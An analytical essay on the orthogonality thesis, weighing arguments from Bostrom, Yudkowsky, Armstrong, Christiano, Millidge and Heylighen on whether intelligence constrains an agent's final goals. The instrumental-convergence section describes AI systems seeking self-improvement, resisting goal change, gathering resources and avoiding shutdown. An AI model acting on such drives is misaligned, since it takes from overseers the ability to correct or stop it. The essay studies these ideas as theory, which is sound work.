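# Arguments that general intelligence constrains which goals an agent can have

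## What the orthogonality thesis says and what would count against it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he qualified it with the phrase "more or less". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines are at right angles. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

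The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If the thesis is true, such a machine could be more intelligent than any human and still have no other final goal. Bostrom concluded that we should not assume a superintelligence (a mind far beyond human ability) will have the values people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity and benevolence.

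Some critics of the thesis argue that certain goals take too much computation, or that goals shift as a mind's understanding grows. Others think that cognition depends on a drive to stay alive, that minds form their goals as they develop, or that competition eliminates petty goals. Still others doubt that trained neural networks have a definite final goal. How much these objections weaken the thesis depends on which version of it is meant, because its defenders have used the same name for several different claims.

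### Bostrom's definition and his exceptions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The definition doesn't include wisdom, good taste, or a sense of which ends are worth pursuing. He illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly around his preference, which is all Bostrom's definition requires.

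The definition prevents an objector from settling the argument just by building good sense into the meaning of "intelligent" and then concluding that no intelligent being would maximize paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article that sets out the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a machine able to enclose a star in solar collectors has the same power over the world whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

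The phrase "more or less" covers three exceptions that Bostrom lists. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motives, since these take up memory. A goal may need to be part of an agent's decision process for the agent to have it at all, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, a mind that can modify itself might not remain intelligent for long if it has an urgent desire to be stupid.

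Bostrom treats these exceptions as minor qualifications. Limits on memory and processing restrict only what less intelligent agents can want. An intelligent agent that wants to be stupid is a more interesting case, because it could exist but would not stay intelligent for long. Several objections in later sections amount to the claim that this exception covers far more goals than Bostrom supposed.

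Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong wrote more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". For example, an agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would become if it were more intelligent (roughly, a mathematical sentence just beyond what that being could prove), and this goal moves out of reach with every gain in intelligence. Another agent might have a goal so intricate that it would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. Armstrong therefore defended a restricted version: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This version concerns only which agents could exist. It leaves aside how they might come about or stay as they are, and whether an agent could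 move freely from one combination of intelligence and goal to another.

### Possible, costless, likely

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. Weak orthogonality is the claim that, for any tractable goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent that pursues it can exist. A goal is tractable if a capable agent with enough incentive could work out how to achieve it. Arbital's examples of intractable goals include making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is a contradiction, and making a scrambled numerical digest of the universe's state equal zero as often as possible. No sum of money would help anyone do either, so it doesn't count against the thesis if no agent can do them for their own sake.

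Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal itself. Yudkowsky tests this with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble responding. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy (a complete plan of action) would produce, and they would search for a policy that produces many. They would go on eating and doing science, since starved and ignorant people make few paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to solve the same two problems. If strong orthogonality is true, it should be able to solve them at least as well as an agent that is paid to make paperclips, without needing blind spots or contortions to keep it on task.

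Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the argument using tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A man who must sell cubes to feed his family keeps selling them even if they are boring. Some other mind could have the same calculations he runs wired directly to its actions.

The bribe does show that both agents face the same planning problem, but it is less clear that everything else about them is the same. The man selling cubes has a family, a body and ordinary human motives that kept him learning long before anyone wanted cubes. The argument assumes that another agent could have his competence with something else in place of these. Defenders and critics of strong orthogonality disagree about whether that replacement adds any difficulty.

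The third reading is empirical orthogonality, the claim that highly capable systems could plausibly end up with arbitrary goals after real training, selection and self-modification. The term comes from *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that anyone should expect realistic development to produce one. In a short post, *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, Nate Showell similarly asks what is practically achievable.

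Defenders of the thesis recognize this distinction when they are being careful. Bostrom notes that although most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement warns that the thesis does not establish how hard a given goal is to create, and that any method of growing AIs will favour some preferences over others. But the same writers also hold the practical view, adding in *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement, that superintelligences built with current methods could end up with an enormously wide variety of final goals. This additional claim needs its own evidence.

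### What evidence would refute each reading

To refute weak orthogonality for the paperclip maximizer, someone would have to prove that no system of any design, on any amount of hardware, could plan superbly and have paperclips as its final goal. A long record of failed attempts to build one would not be enough, and neither would showing that a particular design is unsuitable, because the claim is only that at least one suitable design exists.

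This makes weak orthogonality very hard to refute, and its defenders may make it even harder by excluding some goals. A reader commenting on Arbital's article raised circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which defenders exclude from the thesis. The reader objected that if "goal" comes to mean whatever a powerful agent is able to want, the thesis is a tautology. Yudkowsky replied that excluding circular preferences makes no important difference, since paperclip maximizers and friendly machines would both remain possible. That seems right for paperclips, but the thesis is then only as informative as the list of goals its defenders commit to in advance.

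Strong orthogonality is easier to refute. It would be false if, given equal resources, a system that makes paperclips for their own sake always needed more machinery or always planned worse than one that makes them for pay. In Arbital's example, a paperclip maximizer might need some defect in its self-understanding to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the defect might limit its intelligence. Yudkowsky would also count it against the thesis if it were especially difficult for an agent to work out how to go on pursuing paperclips, or how to build a successor that would pursue them. He would not excuse this as part of the difficulty of the goal. He and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how large a loss of efficiency should count.

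To refute empirical orthogonality, it would be enough to show that capable systems from many different starting points tend to drift away from narrow targets and towards the same few ends. A paperclip maximizer would then be implausible, even though nothing ruled it out. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists observations that would instead support orthogonality, including models that preserve their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes, self-modifying systems that protect the arbitrary goals they inherited, and agents with rigid, narrow aims that routinely beat agents devoted to becoming more intelligent.

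One of the three readings can be false while another is true. If some goals made an agent a few percent harder to build or run, strong orthogonality would be false, but weak orthogonality would still hold because such an agent would still be possible. Empirical orthogonality might also hold, if real development is not competitive enough for so small a disadvantage to matter. Conversely, even if paperclip maximizers are possible and no harder to build or run than other agents, it doesn't follow that we should expect to meet one. A pack of cards in perfect suit order is possible and no harder to hold than any other pack, but nobody expects to get one by shuffling.

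Arguments about the thesis often confuse empirical orthogonality with Bostrom's claim about possible agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for instance, includes an argument that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of organisms, and it bears on empirical orthogonality if AI development resembles evolution in the relevant way. But it does little against Bostrom's claim, which doesn't require intelligence and values to be separate in evolved minds. None of the objections in the following sections depends on the claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and feel bound to act on them.

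### The positive case

The oldest support comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom uses this against the objection that great intelligence brings certain beliefs, which in turn bring certain motives. If Hume is right, the beliefs alone would not produce the motives. Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on Hume, so he offers three ways it could survive if Hume is wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motives its beliefs produced. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs in the first place. Or a machine might be so alien that it steered towards a goal without having anything that corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

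Yudkowsky uses Hume slightly differently. How many paperclips a given policy would produce, and which policy would produce the most, are questions of fact. An agent can answer both without forming any view about what is good, so its indifference to the good need not make it a worse physicist or planner. This supports weak orthogonality. It also lends some support to the strong form, because it rules out one way in which such an agent might have had to be defective. But the argument has a gap, which Arbital acknowledges. A thinker with limited time has to rank the experiments it could run and the questions it could pursue, and Hume's distinction does not supply a ranking. The distinction also has no bearing on which desires a training process is likely to produce.

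A cruder argument appeals to the number of possible minds. If a design takes a million bits to specify, there are 2^1,000,000 designs, which gives many chances for at least one of them to want paperclips. Arbital includes the rejoinder that the same reasoning would imply that brilliant minds could believe 2 + 2 = 5. A large space of designs can still lack minds with a particular combination of traits. At best the argument weakens the intuition that all intelligent things must resemble people.

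Mathematical designs for ideal agents give firmer support. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as an optimal learner for an unknown environment. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its history so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then calculates the rewards each program predicts for each possible course of action, averages the predictions by weight, and takes the first step of the course with the highest total. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward across all environments under that weighting, although other agents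 may do better in particular environments.

Armstrong points out that anyone can pair a measurable goal with a reward signal, and that AIXI will work with whatever signal they give it. Its calculation is the same whether the reward depends on the number of paperclips or the number of lives saved.

However, AIXI is not computable, so nobody could build it, and the computable approximations need impractically large amounts of hardware. According to Arbital, even the computable variant AIXI-tl can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, and it would not be easy to change the design so that its goal was to make diamonds in the world. An AIXI connected to a paperclip counter would therefore try to maximize the counter's reading, and a rigged counter would satisfy that goal as well as an accurate one.

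The scheme also does not accept every utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to utility functions in general, but an optimal policy is only guaranteed to exist if the function is continuous. The paper's counterexample is an agent that can press a button once, earning 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so no best policy exists. "Any utility function" is therefore an overstatement, even for ideal agents. This only slightly weakens the thesis, because an agent that presses at step 1,000 still earns 0.999, and no agent can earn more than 1.

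Together, these designs make a good case that an ideal agent's goal can be chosen freely, which is weak orthogonality for agents with unlimited resources. They leave open whether the same holds for agents with limited resources. Yudkowsky replies that he knows of no reason why a happiness maximizer could run on limited resources if a paperclip maximizer could not. He also mentions designs for agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves, which likewise leave the utility function free. According to Arbital, as of early 2017 the computing time for these designs grew roughly as a double exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. With growth like 2^(2^n), n = 10 already gives a number of more than 300 digits. Much work remains before anyone could run such a machine, and some goals could turn out to need extra computing resources at any stage of that work.

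Armstrong tries to close this gap with a thought experiment. He imagines a super-agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G, which is given the task of designing an agent that could exist in the real world and would achieve G there. The super-agent would be intelligent enough to design the best one available. Although the super-agent could never exist, the agent it designs could, and that would be the highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G that the thesis calls for.

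Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal G, the super-agent would fail to find an efficient agent with that goal. They also have to say that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive would fail, and that no pattern of training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. He finds these claims extraordinary, but admits that they all follow from the claim that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist, and only show how strong that claim is. The thought experiment therefore makes the thesis harder to deny but doesn't prove it, because if no efficient agent with goal G could exist, the super-agent would have nothing to find.

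Armstrong also describes a way to build a superintelligence with a given goal, G. If someone could build an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, they could connect it to a merely human-level AI that has goal G. The human-level AI would ask what each option would lead to and pick whichever serves G best, so the pair would behave as a superintelligence with goal G. A critic has to explain why an oracle is impossible or why connecting the two would fail. This is a serious argument for weak orthogonality, and it suggests that any extra difficulty in building an agent with a particular goal might be modest. However, it depends on a thin notion of having a goal. Armstrong counts an agent as having one if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and a critic who thinks that goals involve more than this will not accept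 that the pair has goal G in the relevant sense.

Armstrong concedes that his results cannot "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build. For those agents, he argues mainly against convergence, the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Most of his arguments don't rule out a mere tendency toward such goals, which is a much weaker claim but all that a critic of empirical orthogonality needs. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

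The last support is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro made the case in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarizes him as arguing that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Bostrom makes a similar argument about survival. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. But a paperclip maximizer would accept its own destruction if that led to more paperclips, and software that can copy itself freely may not need to preserve any particular body or machine.

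Convergence matters to the thesis because it supplies the ranking that Hume's distinction left out. A paperclip maximizer has no curiosity for its own sake, but if research leads to more paperclips, an agent that is good at planning will do the research, and it can choose which experiments to run first by how many paperclips it expects them to yield. Arbital concludes that an agent with such a goal suffers no disadvantage in its day-to-day operations. This is the main argument for strong orthogonality among agents with limited resources, and it is a good one so long as the agent can foresee which inquiries will serve its goal.

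Instrumental convergence also has limits. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the claim that power is a convergent goal as describing a default tendency among agents with most possible final goals, which leaves room for exceptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes that an argument that gives the direction of an incentive but not its size does not yield a prediction. Bostrom himself allows that an agent with reliable advisers might not bother to become more intelligent, and he cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

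What convergence implies for empirical orthogonality is harder to judge. If agents with quite different final goals do the same research and hoard the same resources, a process that selects on behaviour can barely distinguish them, and odd goals could survive it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an agent can show curiosity without having it as a final goal, but disputes that this settles what selection will favour once agents start to reflect on their goals and revise their beliefs about the world.

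## Goals that cost too much to compute or represent

Real agents have limited time, memory and energy, and some goals may require more of these than others. If so, ideal agents such as AIXI would be a poor guide to the agents anyone could build. This objection doesn't depend on a theory about where values come from.

A goal can be hard to achieve, hard to represent, or hard to use as a guide for everyday computation. Strong orthogonality already allows for the first of these difficulties.

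### Achieving a goal and representing it

Yudkowsky's example of a goal that is too hard to achieve is making the SHA-512 digest of the universe's state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns any file into a string of 512 bits, called its digest. Changing one letter of the file scrambles the whole string, and nobody knows a much better way to get a chosen string than to try one file after another. The chance that any one file gives 512 zeros is one in 2^512, or about one in 10^154. By comparison, Seth Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can have performed no more than about 10^120 elementary operations since the Big Bang.

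Strong orthogonality fully accounts for this difficulty. An agent hired to produce zeros would do no better than one that wanted them for their own sake.

The difficulty of representing a goal is different, because an agent may be unable to have a goal it cannot describe. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can move away from heat, but its nervous system is too small to represent a court of law, so the worm cannot want to be acquitted by one. Bostrom accepts this as an exception for unintelligent systems. A critic can argue that the same limit applies to every agent, however intelligent. An agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so its model of the world must leave things out, and some concepts will be too large for it to represent.

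Some goals are too complex for an agent to compute or represent, but Armstrong's restriction to goals of feasible complexity already allows for this. The point also does little to weaken strong orthogonality, because an agent hired to pursue a goal has to represent it too, to know what its employer is paying for. Representing the goal is as difficult for the hired agent as for one that has the goal itself, so it seems fair to treat this as part of the difficulty of the goal.

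An agent can also describe a goal indirectly. In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano gives the example of wanting whatever is written in a certain envelope. The description is short even if the letter is long, but the agent will need to read the letter before it can do much to pursue the goal.

Paperclips are easy to represent. Any system that understood office supplies would already have the concept. Human welfare is much harder to describe, so difficulty of representation would be more of an obstacle to a benevolent machine than to a paperclip maximizer. Christiano makes a similar point about the orthogonality thesis in general. If the thesis fails, he thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be an exception, and he expects that most plausible failures would be bad news.

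### Christiano's efficiency objection

Christiano mainly worries about how much computation it takes for a goal to guide a system's routine decisions. A large system constantly decides what to store, which subproblem to work on and when to stop. He suggests that at some level of organization these decisions have to reflect the system's goals, because there may be no way to direct generic mid-level behaviour toward a goal that isn't already built into it. A system with a complex goal would then need at least slightly more computation than one with a simple goal.

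Christiano illustrates this with a system that devotes only 0.0000001% (one part in a billion) of its storage and internal communication to its goal. If the goal took a megabyte to describe, a component of the system could hold a full copy only if it had a petabyte of storage (a billion megabytes). If the goal took a kilobyte, a component would need only a terabyte, so the simpler goal could inform much finer details of the system's behaviour. The alternative is that a system can carry out arbitrarily large internal computations that are mostly independent of its goals, and Christiano thinks that orthogonality in its literal form almost requires this.

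He also raises the possibility that some useful algorithms work by optimizing sensory signals. Redirecting them towards something in the outside world might then take up a constant fraction of an agent's resources. He gives both as examples of what could go wrong, without predicting that either will. More broadly, he objects that nobody understands such systems well enough to be 99% confident in the thesis, as Yudkowsky was. He thinks the only robust argument for it concerns agents with unlimited resources and so has no bearing on efficiency.

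To estimate how much a small loss of efficiency would matter, Christiano proposes a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so a project one standard deviation above typical is twice as productive as a typical one. One project's goal gives it a 5% handicap.

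On a log scale, each project's luck has a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the handicap is ln 0.95, or about −0.05. If the two projects' luck is independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.69, or about 0.98. The handicapped project wins whenever luck puts it ahead by more than 0.05, about a twentieth of that standard deviation, which happens about 48% of the time.

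The result depends heavily on the amount of luck involved. If luck had a standard deviation of 10% instead of a factor of two, the handicapped project would win only about 35% of the time. Christiano notes that the handicap also matters more over a long race, if good and bad luck average out. If the projects drew their luck afresh in each of 100 periods and the sum of the logarithms decided the winner, the handicapped project's chance would fall to about 30%. The handicap also matters more when there are more competitors. With ten projects, one of them handicapped, that project's chance falls from 10% to about 8.9%, a proportionally bigger loss than falling from 50% to 48%. After taking his other views into account, Christiano guessed that the overall loss might be tenths of a percent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic.

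Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they were using different standards. Yudkowsky was willing to call the thesis true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, with roughly equal technology. Christiano had assumed that the agent's relative efficiency must approach 100% as systems become more sophisticated. He would have called the thesis "very likely" if it required only 50% efficiency, but he still thought 99% confidence was far too high. He prefers the stricter standard because people can easily convince themselves that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001%.

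Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* gives Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting that an agent needs little extra computation to pursue resources as a means to another goal. It replies to critics who think an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than one that only wants to turn them into paperclips. A paperclip maximizer that searches space for matter needs probes, so it gathers titanium and lays rails to move it. Each step has to serve the larger plan without spoiling it. An agent that only hoards matter needs the same probes, titanium and rails, and has to coordinate them just as carefully.

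An agent laying rails to carry titanium can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. Its final goal matters only when a choice could have distant consequences, such as whether to build an independent superintelligence that only wants to lay rails. Most of the agent's thinking goes into designing probes and factories, and very little into checking whether the plan produces paperclips or a hoard of resources. Yudkowsky allows that a demanding goal such as human flourishing might require 5% more computation, because the agent might have to make sure that none of its own computations were sentient. He replies that a competent agent would simply do the extra computation. It could avoid this by delegating the work to agents that needed less computation because they wanted only to hoard resources, but they would never give the resources back.

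This is a good answer to the doubt that large computations can be mostly independent of an agent's goals. Laying rails is one such computation, and there must be many others. The answer is more convincing for paperclips than for human flourishing, where almost any decision might matter morally. Both men are reasoning from examples, so neither can say whether the real overhead would be 5%, 50% or nothing.

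Whether a 5% loss would refute strong orthogonality depends on which agents we compare. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips, both agents pursue the same goal and differ only in why they pursue it. If human flourishing requires an agent to check its computations for sentience, an agent hired to pursue that goal has to check them too. The loss then comes from the goal itself and doesn't refute strong orthogonality. But the 95% standard compares a paperclip maximizer with every other agent, including those with different goals. By that standard, the loss Christiano describes does count, and a version of the thesis that allowed no loss would probably be false for complex goals. Anyone who expects agents with different goals to compete needs to compare agents across goals.

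### Why efficient systems store their solutions

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that building an agent that can pursue any goal takes a lot of computation. He describes an agent with three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of each action, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that chooses the plan with the best ones. An engineer could change this agent's goal by replacing only the reward function, and the agent could then use the same world model and planner to pursue the new goal.

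Planning like this at every step takes a lot of computation. Many reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards by trial and error, avoid it by learning directly which action to take in each situation, or how much reward to expect from each action. In effect, they do their planning during training and store the results. The stored results are quick to use, but a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another.

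Systems can specialize further by learning only the facts about the world that affect the reward they are trained on. They then lack facts that would matter only for other rewards. To be ready to pursue any goal, a system would have to learn both kinds of facts and give up every shortcut that works only for particular tasks. Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off, and that we should not expect it by default.

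Research on "reward-free exploration" supports him and quantifies the resources needed. In this setting, an agent explores an unfamiliar environment before it knows its reward. It then learns the reward and must produce a near-optimal policy without further exploration. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm that can do this for any number of reward functions after a single period of exploration. So an agent can prepare for any goal, at least in environments small enough to list state by state.

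Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved how much an agent must explore if it doesn't yet know its reward. Suppose an environment has S states and A available actions, each attempt lasts H steps, and the agent must come within ε of the best possible reward. An agent that must be ready for every reward needs a number of attempts that grows as H³S²A/ε². If it knows in advance that the reward will come from a fairly small set, it needs only about H³SA/ε², at least when ε is small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first number is S times the second, so in an environment with 1,000 states, being ready for every reward would take roughly a thousand times as many attempts.

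Realistic environments have too many states to list, so a learner has to generalize from their features. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Wang (2020) found that the amount of exploration needed depends on how much structure the environment has. In one setting, this amount did not depend on the number of states, but in another with less structure, every algorithm needed an exponential number of samples.

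Millidge is therefore right that being ready for every goal takes more resources, and sometimes far more. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't require any single agent to be ready for every goal, so a paperclip maximizer can specialize in paperclips. Millidge recognizes this and distinguishes orthogonality in design, the claim that someone could build an AI to optimize any given goal, from orthogonality at runtime, the ability of one AI to switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His argument is only about orthogonality at runtime. When readers objected that the thesis had always been about design, he agreed that he needed a different name for his subject and suggested "well factoredness".

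The theorems lend some support to orthogonality in design, because the lower figure of H³SA/ε² is enough exploration for any one reward the designer chooses, however strange. Some rewards may need less.

A generally intelligent agent could not specialize completely, however. A paperclip maximizer that mines asteroids, negotiates with people and studies physics would have to adopt many intermediate goals, including some that its designers never foresaw. It would need much of the flexibility that Millidge describes, whatever its final goal. This helps Yudkowsky's case, because a system that can adopt many unforeseen intermediate goals could presumably pursue an unusual final goal too.

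Millidge's argument has more force against empirical orthogonality. A trained system will be best at pursuing goals similar to those whose solutions it has stored, and it may need a lot more training to pursue very different ones. One of his readers suggested that large models trained on broad data are good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible in that data, which covers most goals a human might have. Paperclip production is well within that range, though converting the whole universe into paperclips may not be. Millidge thinks the important unknown is how quickly the resources a system needs grow as it becomes more flexible, for the kinds of systems we might soon build. Faster growth would favour many specialised systems over a few very general ones.

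### Heylighen's argument from the frame problem

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, goes further than Christiano or Millidge, arguing in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that separating intelligence from values would make intelligence impossible. His argument is based on what he calls the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant in a complex world.

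The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and Heylighen assumes a game of about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. He also considers a chatbot that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which gives 10,000^500 = 10^2000 possible answers. No computer could calculate the utility of each one and choose the best.

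People and machines deal with such large numbers of possibilities by using heuristics, rules of thumb for which ones to ignore. Heylighen observes that most heuristics work only for a particular kind of problem. Almost the only general one is hill-climbing, in which the agent moves to whichever nearby option looks best and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. A utility function that scores only final results doesn't help the agent choose these moves, so the agent also needs a way to judge whether each small step is likely to lead in the right direction.

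Heylighen thinks that values limit the possibilities an agent has to consider by filtering out whatever is irrelevant. Living things have many evolved preferences that direct their attention, and he argues that language models pick up similar filters from human writing. If a developer forced an AI to reject every consideration except its utility function, it would lose these filters and have to deal with the full range of possibilities again.

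He expects the problem to be worst for broad instrumental goals such as eliminating obstacles. A paperclip maximizer would have to consider hurricanes, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and many other threats, find a solution to each, and then check how the solutions interact. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but leads to rust, and replacing the metal with concrete leads to concrete rot. Because the list never ends, he concludes that scenarios involving such goals are astronomically implausible.

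There are too many possible answers to search exhaustively. Lloyd's limit implies that the whole universe could have performed only 10^120 operations in its history. At one operation per answer, evaluating every 30-word answer would have taken all of them, and the same number of operations would have covered only one in every 10^1880 answers of 500 words.

Chess is less clear-cut. Heylighen calls its 4 × 10^88 sequences "absolutely uncomputable", but that number is well below 10^120. Still, no machine of ordinary size could count through them in any practical amount of time. According to *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so the count would take more than 10^20 times the age of the universe.

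But counting sequences exaggerates the difficulty of chess, because many sequences lead to the same position. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about games and reinforcement learning, puts the number of positions at 10^47. Given enough memory, which is a large assumption, the same one-kilogram computer could perform about 5,000 operations on every position in one second.

Other searches can be shortened even more. Suppose the utility of a 500-word answer is the number of times the letter "e" appears in it. There are still 10^2000 possible answers, but anyone can find the best one by taking the word with the most e's and writing it 500 times. The SHA-512 goal is at the opposite extreme, because a near miss gives no clue about where to find a success. Both searches are enormous, and whether the goal has structure that an agent can use determines whether the search is easy or hopeless. Heylighen's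 calculation therefore rules out maximizing a utility function by checking every option, but he needs a further argument to show that a paperclip maximizer couldn't find good shortcuts.

The calculation also applies equally to every goal. An AI devoted to human welfare has the same 10^2000 possible answers to choose from. Unless some goals have useful shortcuts that others lack, the combinatorial explosion gives us no reason to expect benevolent machines rather than paperclip maximizers.

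Under Bostrom's definition, a paperclip maximizer only has to be very skilled at planning, so it does not need the best possible plan. Ordinary companies already make paperclips without a complete list of possible obstacles, such as hurricanes and termites. A machine could also deal with the most likely problems first and handle the rest as they arose.

Heylighen is more convincing when he says that an agent needs a way to judge its intermediate steps, but these judgments don't have to express separate values. A general who wants only to win a war will still try to hold a bridge if holding it makes victory more likely. His judgment of the bridge is a prediction about whether he will win. If an agent can learn to make such predictions from its final goal alone, it can have the filters Heylighen describes without having any other values.

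### AlphaZero and the closed-world reply

Programmers have built strong chess programs in both ways, so chess provides a direct test. Stockfish, a world-champion program in 2016, evaluated positions using features that human experts had chosen, including material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. These features resemble the many separate values in Heylighen's account. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced AlphaZero, which began with only the rules of the game and a single objective. At the end of each game it received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

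AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The program uses these to guide a search through possible continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly but the search has not yet explored much. It then chooses a move based on the search. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result and its move probabilities are closer to the choices the search made. The improved network then guides the next games.

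AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and plays randomly. As training continues, it learns to estimate how good each position is, using only the final objective, the score at the end of the game. Hill-climbing requires this kind of local judgment.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialized processors, and the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. With one minute per move, it had time to examine fewer than five million positions. It left nearly all of Heylighen's 10^88 sequences unexamined, and no one had programmed it to prefer a safe king or a mobile queen.

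Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong at such games. However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so each copy's learning was suited to its own objective. This fits Millidge's view that efficient systems store solutions for particular goals. It also fits orthogonality in design, since a single method produced a strong player for each of three objectives.

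AlphaZero is therefore a counterexample to the general claim that an agent with one objective cannot escape the combinatorial explosion. A critic can still reply that games are closed worlds, and Heylighen draws a similar distinction. He accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. But he argues that most important decisions involve people, markets, weather and other inherently uncertain systems, where extra reasoning soon brings diminishing returns. He cites early evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

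AlphaZero's success at chess is weak evidence that one distant objective would be enough for a machine to learn what to ignore in the real world. AlphaZero was given the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any move without trying it, and it always had a complete list of legal moves. It could also play against itself as often as needed, with a definite score at the end of each game, and its chess training used about 2.9 billion positions. A machine with the goal of making paperclips in the real world would have to discover how the world works, think of options that nobody had listed, and learn from trials that take time and money.

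This counts against orthogonality, though, only if an open world makes some goals harder to pursue than others. Goals may differ in the quality of the feedback they provide. A paperclip maximizer could count its paperclips every day to find out whether its methods were working, whereas human flourishing is difficult to measure and may take decades to assess. If learning shortcuts depends on good feedback, the paperclip maximizer has an easier task than a machine that promotes human flourishing.

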